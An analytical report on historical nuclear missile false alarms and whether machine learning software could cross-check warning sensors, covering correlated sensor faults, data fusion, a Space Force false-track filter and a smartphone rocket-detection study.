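Officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, a follow-up memo, says that it took two or three minutes. Hart and Goldwater list what convinced them:

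- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The conference continued long after the doubt had been resolved. The duty officer at the Pentagon upgraded it partly to make sure everybody knew that nothing was happening. Under standing procedure, the upgrade also launched the Pacific Command's airborne command post, after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

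Engineers then changed the computer program to catch a repeat of the error. Three days later, NORAD reran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the twos came back. The new check did not catch them immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

### Sunlight on cloud, September 1983

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The warning satellites, which had been in service for about a year, viewed the American missile fields at a glancing angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Forden explains that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up in a way that maximized the sunlight reflected from high clouds.

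Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge that night, judged the alarm false. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), the crew spent 15 seconds in shock and Petrov decided in less than five minutes.

Accounts of Petrov's reasoning differ. Forden quotes the best-known explanation, that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* also treats the small number of missiles as the main reason, but adds that Petrov distrusted the satellites. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* calls the decision partly an educated guess, and Petrov also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut."

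Several accounts add that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. If Petrov did decide within five minutes, this can't have been much evidence of a false alarm, because missiles from the American interior would still have been below the radars' horizon. The lack of radar detections could confirm his decision only later.

The accounts also disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Forden says Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, while Peace Magazine reports that the system had already sent it to the general staff automatically. Nobody knows what the general staff would have done if Petrov had called the alarm real.

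### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles. Its resemblance to a Trident missile alarmed Russian radar crews because, Forden explains, a warhead on that path could explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had, for the first time, activated his "nuclear football," the device that connects the Russian president to his military advisers.

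The longer the radars followed the rocket, the clearer it became that it was flying away from Russia. Russia also still had enough satellites to watch the American missile fields around the clock. Forden infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no attack coming from those fields, and thinks the episode probably lasted less than ten minutes. The inference about the display fits poorly with Forden's statement that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack, because seeing that nothing had left the American silos would have given Yeltsin a good reason to wait.

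The scientists' side had issued a launch notification beforehand. It evidently did not help the radar crews in time.

### Could software have used the same evidence?

| Alarm | How long doubt lasted | Evidence in the warning data | Evidence from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Not recorded | No predicted impact points | Khrushchev in New York; radar only days old (one account) |
| Exercise data, 1979 | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars empty | Calm relations with Moscow |
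| Faulty chip, 1980 | 2 to 3 minutes | Satellites and radars empty; displays inconsistent | None needed |
| Soviet satellite, 1983 | Under 5 minutes | Radars empty, but too early to count | Belief that a real attack would be huge; distrust of new satellites |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Probably under 10 minutes | Rocket heading away; no launches from American silos | Launch notification, apparently not used |

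In four of the five cases, a program could have found evidence against the alarm in the warning data. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors were right, so an ordinary hand-written rule could have found the error by comparing the screens with the sensor data. The Thule computer's own output was contradictory, because it reported a near-certain attack but no particular target.

But the evidence was also available to the software of the time, and the alarms went out because nobody had thought to program the comparison. After June 3, 1980, engineers knew which error to look for, but their first attempt at a check failed.

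Petrov dismissed the 1983 alarm mainly because he believed the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. A programmer could turn that belief into a rule that treats any warning of five or fewer missiles as false. The same rule would have correctly dismissed the Norwegian rocket immediately. But that rocket worried Russian officers because they thought a war might begin with a single missile. If they were right, the rule would dismiss a real attack. Whether it is safer to dismiss small attacks or take them seriously depends on the enemy's plans, which sensors can't detect.

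### Two evaluations a week

The five famous alarms were a tiny part of the crews' work. Hart and Goldwater describe how officers at four command posts joined a conference call whenever the data looked odd and brought in more senior people if the possible threat persisted.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
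| Threat assessment conference (adds senior officers) | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference (adds the president) | 0 | 0 |

Crews evaluated a possible threat to North America about twice a week and called a threat assessment conference for about one in every 37 evaluations. As of October 1980, they had never called a missile attack conference.

The exercise data and the faulty chip account for two of the four threat assessment conferences. The other two started with real objects. On October 3, 1979, a West Coast radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide who was on the call, describes in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) hearing NORAD repeat that "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.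 The duty officer held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported "high confidence" in a track that turned out to be a falling space object.

On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine during training. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the first calculation of the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The crews had correctly detected a missile launch, but the missile's destination was in doubt.

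*Let's go No-LOW*, an article against launch on warning, cites the Center for Defense Information's count of 20,784 "false indications of missile attacks" from 1977 through 1984, or about seven a day. The count is close to Hart and Goldwater's figures for routine conferences and probably comes from the same records. If so, the label is misleading, since officers called many routine conferences just because someone had repositioned a sensor. In the same count, just over 5 percent of the indications, or at least 130 a year, needed a second look. That fits the range of 43 to 255 evaluation conferences a year already given for 1977 to 1983.

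Marsh's much stricter count of six false alarms from 1978 to 1980 may be too low. On May 28, 1980, the faulty chip made SAC's display show 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the incident stayed secret until 2012. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment sent false data perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of these errors before June 1980.

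No comparable figures for recent years are public. According to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. A developer trying to show that software beats today's crews would need current figures, which only the military has.

### What this record can't show

In every known case, crews eventually recognized that the alarm was false. Because none of the alarms came from a real attack, a crew that dismissed every alarm without checking would have the same record. The cases therefore don't show how often crews would miss a real attack.

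Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for recognizing the false data in June 1980, but asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that arrived after a burst of false data. They noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real alarm to be ignored.

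Evaluators can count misses on the simpler question of whether a missile has been launched, because countries often test missiles. Wainstein and colleagues report that an American over-the-horizon radar system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches in 1966 and 1967, and so missed about 6 percent. That figure covers one early system and doesn't measure a crew's judgment, but it shows that miss rates can be measured.

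The famous alarms are also a selected sample, known to the public through leaks, declassified memos and interviews that participants gave years later. Three of the five are American, and the evidence for the two Russian cases is thinner. If a false alarm had started a nuclear war, there would probably be no record of it, so the recorded cases were bound to look reassuring.

The circumstances were also mostly favorable. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been more tense. The 1983 alarm did come during a tense period, a few weeks after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. The good decision made under those conditions is encouraging, but it is a single case.

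### Looking for things that are almost never there

Laboratory experiments provide some indirect evidence about misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did, although the tools were no harder to see.

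Part of this effect may come from hurried answers. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their last response, and most of the extra misses disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people kept missing rare targets in harder images even when they could correct themselves.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12 percent.

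Newer research has found that people sometimes report rare things too often. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), people looked at colored dots and judged which were blue. As blue dots became rare, they began to call purple dots blue. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari et al., 2021) reconciled this with the earlier result. People who were told after each answer whether it was right became more reluctant to report rare targets, while people who got no feedback became more willing to.

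Warning crews get feedback, since half an hour after any alarm they know whether missiles have landed. Every attack alarm so far has been false. If the laboratory results carry over to crews, this record should gradually make them want more evidence before they believe an attack is real. They have no reason to become reluctant to report launches, because they see real ones all the time.

People also become worse at detecting signals during a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second.

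Neither kind of experiment reproduces a warning center. The volunteers worked alone on dull tasks with little at stake, while crews work in teams, train constantly and usually have software that flags a hot plume. The flags should protect crews from the lapses Mackworth measured, because nobody has to stare at a dial and wait. They protect less against reluctance to believe in a rare event, because that reluctance affects what people conclude after the flag has appeared.

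## The argument that software can cross-check independent sensors

In four of the five best-documented false alarms, the warning data already held evidence that nobody was attacking. The main argument for machine learning in strategic warning is that software could find such evidence more dependably than people do. It has four premises:

1. A real attack leaves matching traces in several kinds of sensor.
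2. Most false alarms do not.
3. Software can compare the traces within seconds.
4. Crews are slower, or they overlook mismatches.

If all four hold, software should dismiss false alarms sooner than crews can, and it might catch one that a crew would have believed. Supporters rarely state all four, and they differ on whether the main benefit is time or accuracy.

### Who makes the argument

Sarah Mineiro, whom Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes as a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, argues mainly that software would save time. Because an ICBM's flight time is more or less fixed, she argues, every minute that software saves on identifying missiles and working out their paths gives the president another minute. She made this case in January 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, in a debate with Paul Scharre, who has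 written books on military AI. In the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Mineiro favors AI almost everywhere in nuclear command and control except in the automatic release of weapons. She also does not expect it to help write the response to an attack.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggested in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that automated processing could help operators pick out threats and "false cues" from a growing mass of data, but they called many such gains speculative. They expected most nuclear states to add little automation to their warning systems, except for teams of people and machines designed to reduce false alarms.

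Scharre is one of those three authors, so he is less of an opponent than the debate made him look. In 2025 he still thought that buying time was an "admirable goal," and he had no quarrel with simple automated checks. He objected to complex systems that their operators don't understand. A prediction from one of those, he argued, might just give leaders another piece of information they don't know whether to trust. (His other objection, that nobody has training data for a nuclear war, needs separate treatment.)

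The most specific version is also the most recent. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in November, proposes three uses for software:

- combining satellite, radar and intelligence data;
- comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles;
- looking for unusual readings that point to a faulty sensor.

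Agahi does not extend the argument to attack assessment, because judging whether a launch is a real threat takes political and military context that AI systems may lack. The idea of comparing signatures comes from a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative by Hruby and Miller, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They also report that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress in 2020 that people should supervise missile detection instead of approving each step, to make use of the machines' speed.

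*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes the fear of scholars in the opposing camp that automated systems will decide so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone can step in. This is a good objection to software that acts, but it has less force against software that only compares sensor data and reports the result to a crew.

### Multiplying the evidence

The cross-checking argument depends on multiplying the likelihood ratios of independent sensors. Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 1,000,000 before anyone looks at the data. Suppose also that each of two sensors always detects an attack but gives a false alarm once in 1,000 cases. An alarm from either sensor then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

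After one alarm: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1/1,000

After both alarms: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 1/1

One alarm leaves an attack very unlikely. Two make it about as likely as not.

A sensor that reports nothing also provides evidence, and dismissing a false alarm usually depends on it. Suppose the infrared satellites report an attack and the radars don't. If the radars would detect 99 percent of real attacks, the lack of a radar detection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01, which lowers the odds of a real attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

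But as in Petrov's case, a lack of radar detections isn't evidence against an attack until the missiles would have climbed above the horizon. Before that, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds of an attack don't change. A program that ignored the horizon would dismiss every real ICBM attack for about the first ten minutes.

### When two sensors share a fault

Now suppose that 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause, so that both sensors give them at the same moment. The chance of a joint false alarm has two parts:

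- shared faults: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- coincidences between separate faults: 0.00095 × 0.00095 ≈ 0.0000009

The total is about 51 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for fully independent sensors. This fiftyfold increase cuts the combined likelihood ratio from 1,000,000 to about 20,000. The chance that an attack reported by both sensors is real therefore falls from 50 percent to about 2 percent.

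| Share of each sensor's false alarms with a common cause | Joint false alarms per million cases | Chance of a real attack when both sensors report one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 33% |
| 1% | 11 | 8% |
| 5% | 51 | 2% |
| 20% | 201 | 0.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, the second sensor adds nothing at all.

A better classifier would do little to fix this problem if it left the shared false alarms in place. Suppose 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms were shared at the start, and machine learning removed nine in ten of the others. The chance that a joint alarm is real would rise only from 1.93 percent to 1.96 percent. Adding a third sensor of the same quality would raise that chance to about 95 percent if the shared fault did not affect the new sensor, but would leave it at 2 percent if the fault did.

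Nobody has published a figure for the real share. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) warns that two confirming messages "may not be entirely independent" unless analysts fully understand where the uncertainty in each one comes from. The military could make a rough estimate by counting how often false infrared and radar alarms coincide in its own logs. In the example, about 51 of every 1,000 false infrared alarms would coincide with a false radar alarm, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the sensors were independent. But the estimate would come mostly from minor false alarms, and the rare convincing ones may have different causes.

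### Faults that arise after the sensors

Dual phenomenology gives little protection against faults outside the sensors. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND report by Barrett, cites the faulty chip of 1980 as an example.

A systems-safety analysis, *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, reaches a similar conclusion about cyberattacks. It treats a coordinated corruption of the satellite and radar data as unrealistic because the two types of sensor depend on different physics and technology. The weaker point is the system that carries the data from the sensors to the decision-makers.

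A program that compares sensors could catch some of the faults they share, but any bug in it would be a new shared fault. Horowitz and colleagues mention a 2007 software malfunction in which eight F-22 fighters lost their navigation and some of their communications as they crossed the international date line. Having eight aircraft didn't help, because they all carried the same faulty software. Two classifiers, one for infrared and one for radar, could fail together in a similar way if their developers had trained both on the same flawed simulation of a missile.

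### Attacks that do not match, and false alarms that do

A ballistic missile attack leaves matching traces, although they arrive about ten minutes apart. Other weapons fit the first premise less well. Richter and Tom note that cruise missiles and bombers give off much weaker infrared signals than ballistic missiles and don't fly on predictable ballistic paths. Hruby and Miller say that ground radars detect hypersonic missiles later in their flight than ballistic ones. A program that required a match between infrared and radar would report such weapons late or not at all. Hruby and Miller think a warning system might have to confirm hypersonic missiles with two kinds of space sensor. These would still rely on different physics, but a single fault could affect both if they depended on the same satellite links and ground stations.

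The second sensor also has to be working and pointed at the right area. Barrett imagines a peacetime case in which a Russian satellite detects flares near the American missile fields. No other Russian satellite can see the area at that moment, one of the northern radars has been failing its reliability tests, and then a piece of debris destroys the satellite. Russian operators would have very little data to compare when deciding whether the flares were missiles or burning gas and whether the satellite's loss was an accident or sabotage, and faster software would not supply the missing data.

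Real rockets are a bigger exception to the premise that most false alarms don't match. Barrett points out that a missile test by another country, or an American ICBM carrying a conventional warhead, could look genuine to both satellites and radars. Both would have correctly detected a rocket. When the question is whether an attack is under way, a harmless rocket belongs in the bottom row of the table, because anything that makes one sensor report it will make the other report it too.

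Real objects also caused two of the four most serious American alarms in 1979 and 1980. Better software might have helped in those two cases by calculating sooner where the objects would land.

### How much time software could save

A computer can compare two sets of tracks almost instantly, but only after the sensors have produced them. In Blair's timeline, crews take about three minutes after the first detection to give their initial rating. If software gave that rating instantly and every later step happened correspondingly earlier, the president would have about ten minutes to decide instead of seven. This large gain is an upper limit, because people would still need some time to review the result.

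Hruby and Miller describe two ways to gain time before the radars detect anything, and therefore without cross-checking infrared against radar. Software could predict the missiles' path from satellite data alone. Or the system could send an alert as soon as a satellite detected a launch from a site where earlier images had shown preparations, and the radar data could arrive while leaders were already deliberating. Both would start the discussion earlier but on weaker evidence. Mineiro's argument about time therefore partly conflicts with the argument about accuracy, because the quickest warning is sent before any cross-checking. Hruby and Miller recognize this danger and insist that speed must not come at the expense of accuracy.

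The Cold War false alarms give little support to the claim that crews overlook mismatches, but more to the claim that crews are slow. In 1979 and 1980, officers noticed within minutes that the sensors had detected nothing. In June 1980, however, bomber crews had orders to start their engines before anyone had established whether the attack was real, and a five-second comparison could have been finished before those orders went out.

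Barrett also values speed because a minor alarm that crews would have time to explain in a calm period becomes dangerous in a crisis if they can't explain it before leaders must choose whether to launch. Software that reached the same conclusions as the crew, but sooner, would therefore still reduce the risk.

The claim that crews are slow will probably hold more strongly as the amount of data grows. Hruby and Miller expect that tracking hypersonic missiles will take a network of dozens to hundreds of satellites, and that people will struggle to process its output in time. An officer in 1980 could phone a radar site and ask the crew whether they saw anything, but nobody could check several hundred satellites that way.

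### Combining the data early or late

Engineers can combine sensor data at different stages, and the stage determines whether there are separate results to cross-check. In late fusion, separate software analyzes each sensor's data, and a final step compares the results. In early fusion, one model takes in measurements from all the sensors and produces a single score.

Early fusion can pick up a faint missile that neither sensor would have reported alone. Richter and Tom add that it reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails.

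The drawback is that the single score may not show where the evidence came from. If infrared and radar each provide a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the product is 1,000,000. The product is the same if a fault in the infrared data produces a ratio of 1,000,000 and the radar data are uninformative. A crew would treat these two cases very differently if it saw both ratios, but it could not tell them apart from the product alone.

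Researchers connected with a Chinese missile test complex in Xinjiang have tried to speed up and automate missile recognition by fusing data from many sensors, and other military authors have used AI models to merge several sensors' measurements into one output. Richter and Tom argue that operators of such systems, under time pressure, may rely on a high-confidence combined result instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree.

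A preference for early fusion would fit the fears that Chinese authors describe. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that their authors worried mainly about missed attacks. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this to China's fear of a sudden disarming strike that its sensors would fail to detect. Early fusion helps most with faint signals, so it suits a military that worries more about missed attacks than about false alarms.

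Some of the evidence on China points the other way. Several Chinese studies try to reduce false alarms within a single type of sensor, for example by finding out what causes them in infrared satellites. That work is compatible with keeping the sensors separate. Richter and Tom accept that fusion does not rule out dual phenomenology. They list what would suggest that China does practice it:

- fused results that only advise, and do not form the basis for nuclear use;
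- separate algorithms for each type of sensor;
- more discussion of false alarms among senior leaders.

They have found few signs of any of these.

The United States is also fusing data. Hruby and Miller report that NORAD was working with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, on Pathfinder, a system that combines military, commercial and government sensors to help with early warning. A country could in principle get both benefits by using early fusion to search for faint tracks and two separate chains of software to confirm them.

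How the software words its reports also matters. In 1983, the Soviet system showed Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike." Horowitz and colleagues suggest that displaying only the flash the satellite had measured would have represented the evidence more accurately. The crew would then have to interpret the flash, which takes time.

### Whether the comparison needs machine learning

Even if all four premises hold, they support using software, but not machine learning in particular. A hand-written rule would have been enough in 1979 and 1980. Such a rule needs no training data, and engineers can read it line by line after a failure.

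Mineiro uses a legal definition of artificial intelligence that includes any machine-based system able to make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Hand-written rules could meet this definition, so her statement that AI already works throughout the warning system may be true even if none of that AI uses machine learning.

Rules also suit cautious institutions. Horowitz and colleagues point out that rule-based systems have been used in nuclear operations for decades, and in 2019 they doubted that risk-averse governments would be among the first to use machine learning there. But rules cope badly with situations their writers did not foresee.

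*An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical* goes further and calls learning systems that analyze additional data "superfluous" as long as the satellite and radar channels keep their integrity. It argues that ensuring this integrity is the better investment. This seems too strong, because even an infrared sensor in perfect condition picks up sunlight reflected off clouds, and something has to distinguish that from a missile's exhaust plume.

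Machine learning has the most to offer in that earlier task of reading each sensor. Hruby and Miller say it is particularly useful where nobody can write down the relationship between the data and the answer. Telling a rocket's flicker from a wildfire's is that kind of problem. But an ordinary program can compare infrared and radar data, because physics largely fixes a ballistic missile's path once its engines stop. The program can calculate where the radars should find the missile and check whether they do.

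### Software that checks the warning system

Supporters reply that software can look for shared faults as well. Hruby and Miller suggest that it could diagnose sensor failures and recognize patterns of errors that reveal a faulty warning system. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical failures caused several of the past alarms.

The earlier arithmetic supports the idea. With a 5 percent share of common faults, better classifiers made almost no difference. A monitor that caught nine in ten of those faults would cut joint false alarms from 51 in a million cases to about 6. It would also raise the chance that a joint alarm is real from 2 percent to about 14 percent, provided it didn't reject real attacks.

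That proviso is serious. A common method is to train a program on normal data and have it flag whatever looks abnormal. Training is easy because there are decades of normal data, but a real attack would also look extremely abnormal. Horowitz and colleagues make this point about software that looks for signs that an enemy is preparing a surprise attack. They write that machine learning could, at best, indicate that some behavior was out of the ordinary. A monitor that treated unusual missile counts as a sign of broken equipment might reject the warning of a real attack.

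A safer design would monitor the equipment for faults and ignore the apparent number of missiles. It could check whether every command post was receiving the same numbers, whether each message on a screen matched a message from a sensor, and whether each sensor still responded correctly to a test signal. An attack should not affect the results of these checks, at least until it started to destroy equipment. The first two checks would have exposed the fault in June 1980. Ordinary rule-based software could perform both, and machine learning could be kept for subtler problems, such as a detector that slowly drifts.

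Hruby and Miller caution that data on early warning system failures are scarce, so developers would have to simulate failures and take care that the simulations were complete. Simulating failures is still easier than simulating an enemy, because engineers can unplug a cable, corrupt a message or swap in a bad chip on a copy of the system and know exactly what they have done. But they can't list every fault in advance, and the monitor would need separate hardware and software to avoid failing along with the system it checks.

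### The Pentagon's 2026 request

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for software along these lines. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a request for proposals, due by September 24, for AI tools that turn scattered sensor data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software must combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports. The request includes the following requirements and preferences:

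| Subject | What DIU asks for |
|---|---|
| Delay between data arriving and appearing on screen | At most 5 seconds, ideally 2 |
| Data volume | About 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes |
| Explanation | Transparent reasoning, confidence scores and a record of where the data came from |
| Evaluation | Documents that let the government examine the models and their training and test data |
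| Human role | Alerts for analysts, for people supervising the software, or for automated processes |
| Preferred extras | Simulated data for future threats; tests against representative cases; measured gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems |

Some of this answers the objections to early fusion. A record of where each piece of data came from would let a crew see whether an alert rested on two sensors or one, although it would not make the two sensors independent. The allowance for bursts of at least 160 times the normal flow is also sensible, because data would probably surge during a large attack.

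Agahi reasonably cites the project as a sign that the military is exploring AI for this purpose, but a request for software is no evidence that any product can do what the buyer wants. The buyer also may not have strategic warning in mind. The request does not mention nuclear attack, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the project as a tool for missile defense, where operators must decide quickly how to use a limited number of interceptors. Companies will demonstrate their software in an unclassified setting, which probably excludes most real data from the strategic warning system. DIU sets numerical limits for delay and data volume, but none for false alarms or missed missiles.

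## What machine learning has been shown to do with launch data

The Pentagon's September 2026 request describes software that companies have yet to demonstrate, but one machine learning tool for missile warning, the Space Force's False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, already has published results. This track filter helps crews judge whether there is a missile at all, which is the first question they ask about a track.

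### How the filter works

A team led by Anita McCorvey, whose office maintained the warning satellites, won the Space Force's staff competition with the filter. The $3 million prize went toward a budget of $5.4 million, and Northrop Grumman developed the software.

The existing ground software still finds hot spots in the satellite data and joins them into tracks. The filter then examines dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, to judge in real time whether the event is genuine. For instance, a missile climbs and accelerates, while a wildfire stays in place. The developers trained the filter on real rather than simulated satellite data, taken from the operational system's logs. In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 percent of the false ones, and Sodders reports that it did so "without discarding any real-world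 events."

A filter that only removes tracks can't create new false alarms. The risk it adds is that it could remove a real missile's track, so the claim about real events matters much more than the 80 percent figure.

It isn't clear how much the filter would hide from operators. Sodders describes it as reducing the false events they see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that when something doesn't look like a real missile, the system will still show it to the operator, who decides. Perhaps the filter removes the obvious cases and flags the doubtful ones. If operators still see every track it rejects, its mistakes are less dangerous, but the operators have just as many tracks to look at.

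### Whether it entered service

The Space Force planned to accept the filter for operational use by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Whether it did is not public.

Official announcements since then don't settle the matter. Sodders's August 2026 review of Space Systems Command's achievements has a section on the SBIRS satellites but doesn't mention the filter. The omission is only weak evidence that the project failed, since the military doesn't have to announce every software update.

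The new ground software that the Space Force accepted in September 2025 is a separate program. Its developer, SciTec (2025), says that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that it detects more threats, including stealthier ones, and detects them sooner. Space Systems Command also says it speeds up detection, but neither gives an error rate. A false-alarm rate would be especially useful because SciTec says the software makes the system much more sensitive, which usually produces more false tracks.

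The new software may also have affected whether the filter was used. Reim reports that Northrop Grumman was going to install the filter in the SBIRS ground stations at about the time the Space Force was replacing the data processing there. According to Space Operations Command, the new software can take in tools from other programs, so the filter may now run inside it, or the Space Force may have dropped the filter.

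### What the study leaves out

The published account doesn't give the number of real events in the study. If the 100,000 tracks had the published mix of 1,200 false tracks for every real one, only about 83 were real, but developers often add examples of a rare class, so the study may have included thousands of real ones. A perfect record on 83 missiles would be much weaker evidence than one on thousands.

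It also doesn't explain how the developers separated the test data from the training data. Sunlight can glint off cloud at nearly the same angle on two consecutive days. If a random split puts Monday's glint in the training data and Tuesday's in the test data, the filter is tested on a case nearly identical to one it was trained on. The same problem arises with real missiles if two satellites record one launch and one track goes into each set.

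The choice of threshold matters just as much. Suppose the lowest score the filter gave any real track in the study was 0.30. After seeing the scores, the developers could set the threshold at 0.29, which would guarantee that the filter discarded no real event in the study, and then report how many false tracks fell below it. That is a sensible way to set up a filter, but "no real events discarded" would then follow from their choice of threshold. To test the filter, they would have to run it on new launches, one of which might score 0.25 and be discarded. Whether the Space Force ran such a test is not public.

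The labels in the logs may also be wrong, because warning crews presumably decided whether many of the tracks were real. If a crew once dismissed a faint missile as glare, that track would be labeled false, and the filter would be scored as correct for discarding it. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) addresses this problem in radar, where real data sets may contain mislabeled examples that a neural network can memorize. Labels for large launches are probably reliable because other intelligence confirms the launches later, but labels for small rockets in a regional war are more doubtful.

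The study also doesn't cover mass launches. Hundreds of missiles might leave neighboring silos within minutes, and software that joins readings into tracks could confuse one plume with another. The resulting track might seem to jump or change speed in a way no missile does, so the filter might reject it. The Pentagon acknowledges in its request, which covers objects in space as well as missiles, that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects," as Peck reports. Wrongly rejecting a track matters most when an attack consists of one or two missiles, because a filter that wrongly dropped 20 tracks out of 300 would still leave an unmistakable attack on the screen.

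### Rocket launches recorded by phone

Academic researchers publish the details that the Space Force leaves out, though they work on easier problems. In one of the fullest accounts, *Rocket Launch Detection with Smartphone Audio and Transfer Learning*, Popenhagen, Takazawa and Garcés (2025) used phones to listen for real space launches from Cape Canaveral and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

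The phones were 10 to 70 kilometers from the launch pads. The researchers began with 1,089 recordings of 243 launches and kept the 789 clearest, from 233 launches. For examples of other sounds, they used recordings of the minutes before each launch, recordings of explosions, and a public collection of everyday noises such as thunder, chainsaws and snoring. They cut all the recordings into clips of about one second.

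The researchers didn't have enough rocket recordings to train a large network from scratch, so they used transfer learning. They took a Google network that had already learned to classify sounds from more than two million YouTube clips, removed its last layer, and trained a small new classifier in its place to label clips as "rocket" or "noise." They kept all the clips from any one launch together, so that no launch appeared in both the training data and the test data, and repeated the process with 15 different random splits.

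Average accuracy was 95.4 percent. The 97 percent in the abstract comes from the best split, as do the more detailed figures. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the model misclassified 0.98 percent of the noise clips as rockets and missed 15.6 percent of the rocket clips. But a launch lasts more than 100 seconds and fills many clips, and the model made at least one correct detection near the loudest moment in each of the 100 test recordings, so it never missed a whole recording. The Space Force's claim is unclear about the same distinction between missing part of a launch and missing all of it, since a filter could discard some of a missile's tracks without discarding the "event."

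The false alarms look worse in continuous use. Each phone would analyze 7,500 overlapping clips an hour, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. The researchers raised the threshold to 0.6 and then smoothed the scores over about five seconds, which removes isolated detections.

| Setting | Noise clips called "rocket" | False clips per phone per hour at that rate | Test recordings missed |
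|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.98% | 74 | 0 of 100 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 0.76% | 57 | 0 of 100 |
| Threshold 0.6, smoothed | 0.11% (audio from before launches) | 8 | 1 of 100 |

Only one recording of a launch was missed, and other phones detected that launch. Popenhagen and colleagues point out that adding phones reduces misses very quickly if the phones err independently. Dual phenomenology depends on the same assumption, which could fail if a storm over the whole coast affected many phones at once.

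These results probably overstate performance somewhat, because the researchers removed recordings with too much background noise, and a working detector can't do that. Popenhagen (2023), in *Improvements to Machine Learning Model for Near-Real-Time Rocket Detection*, does report that an earlier version had been running on live data on phones near the Florida launch pads since July 2022.

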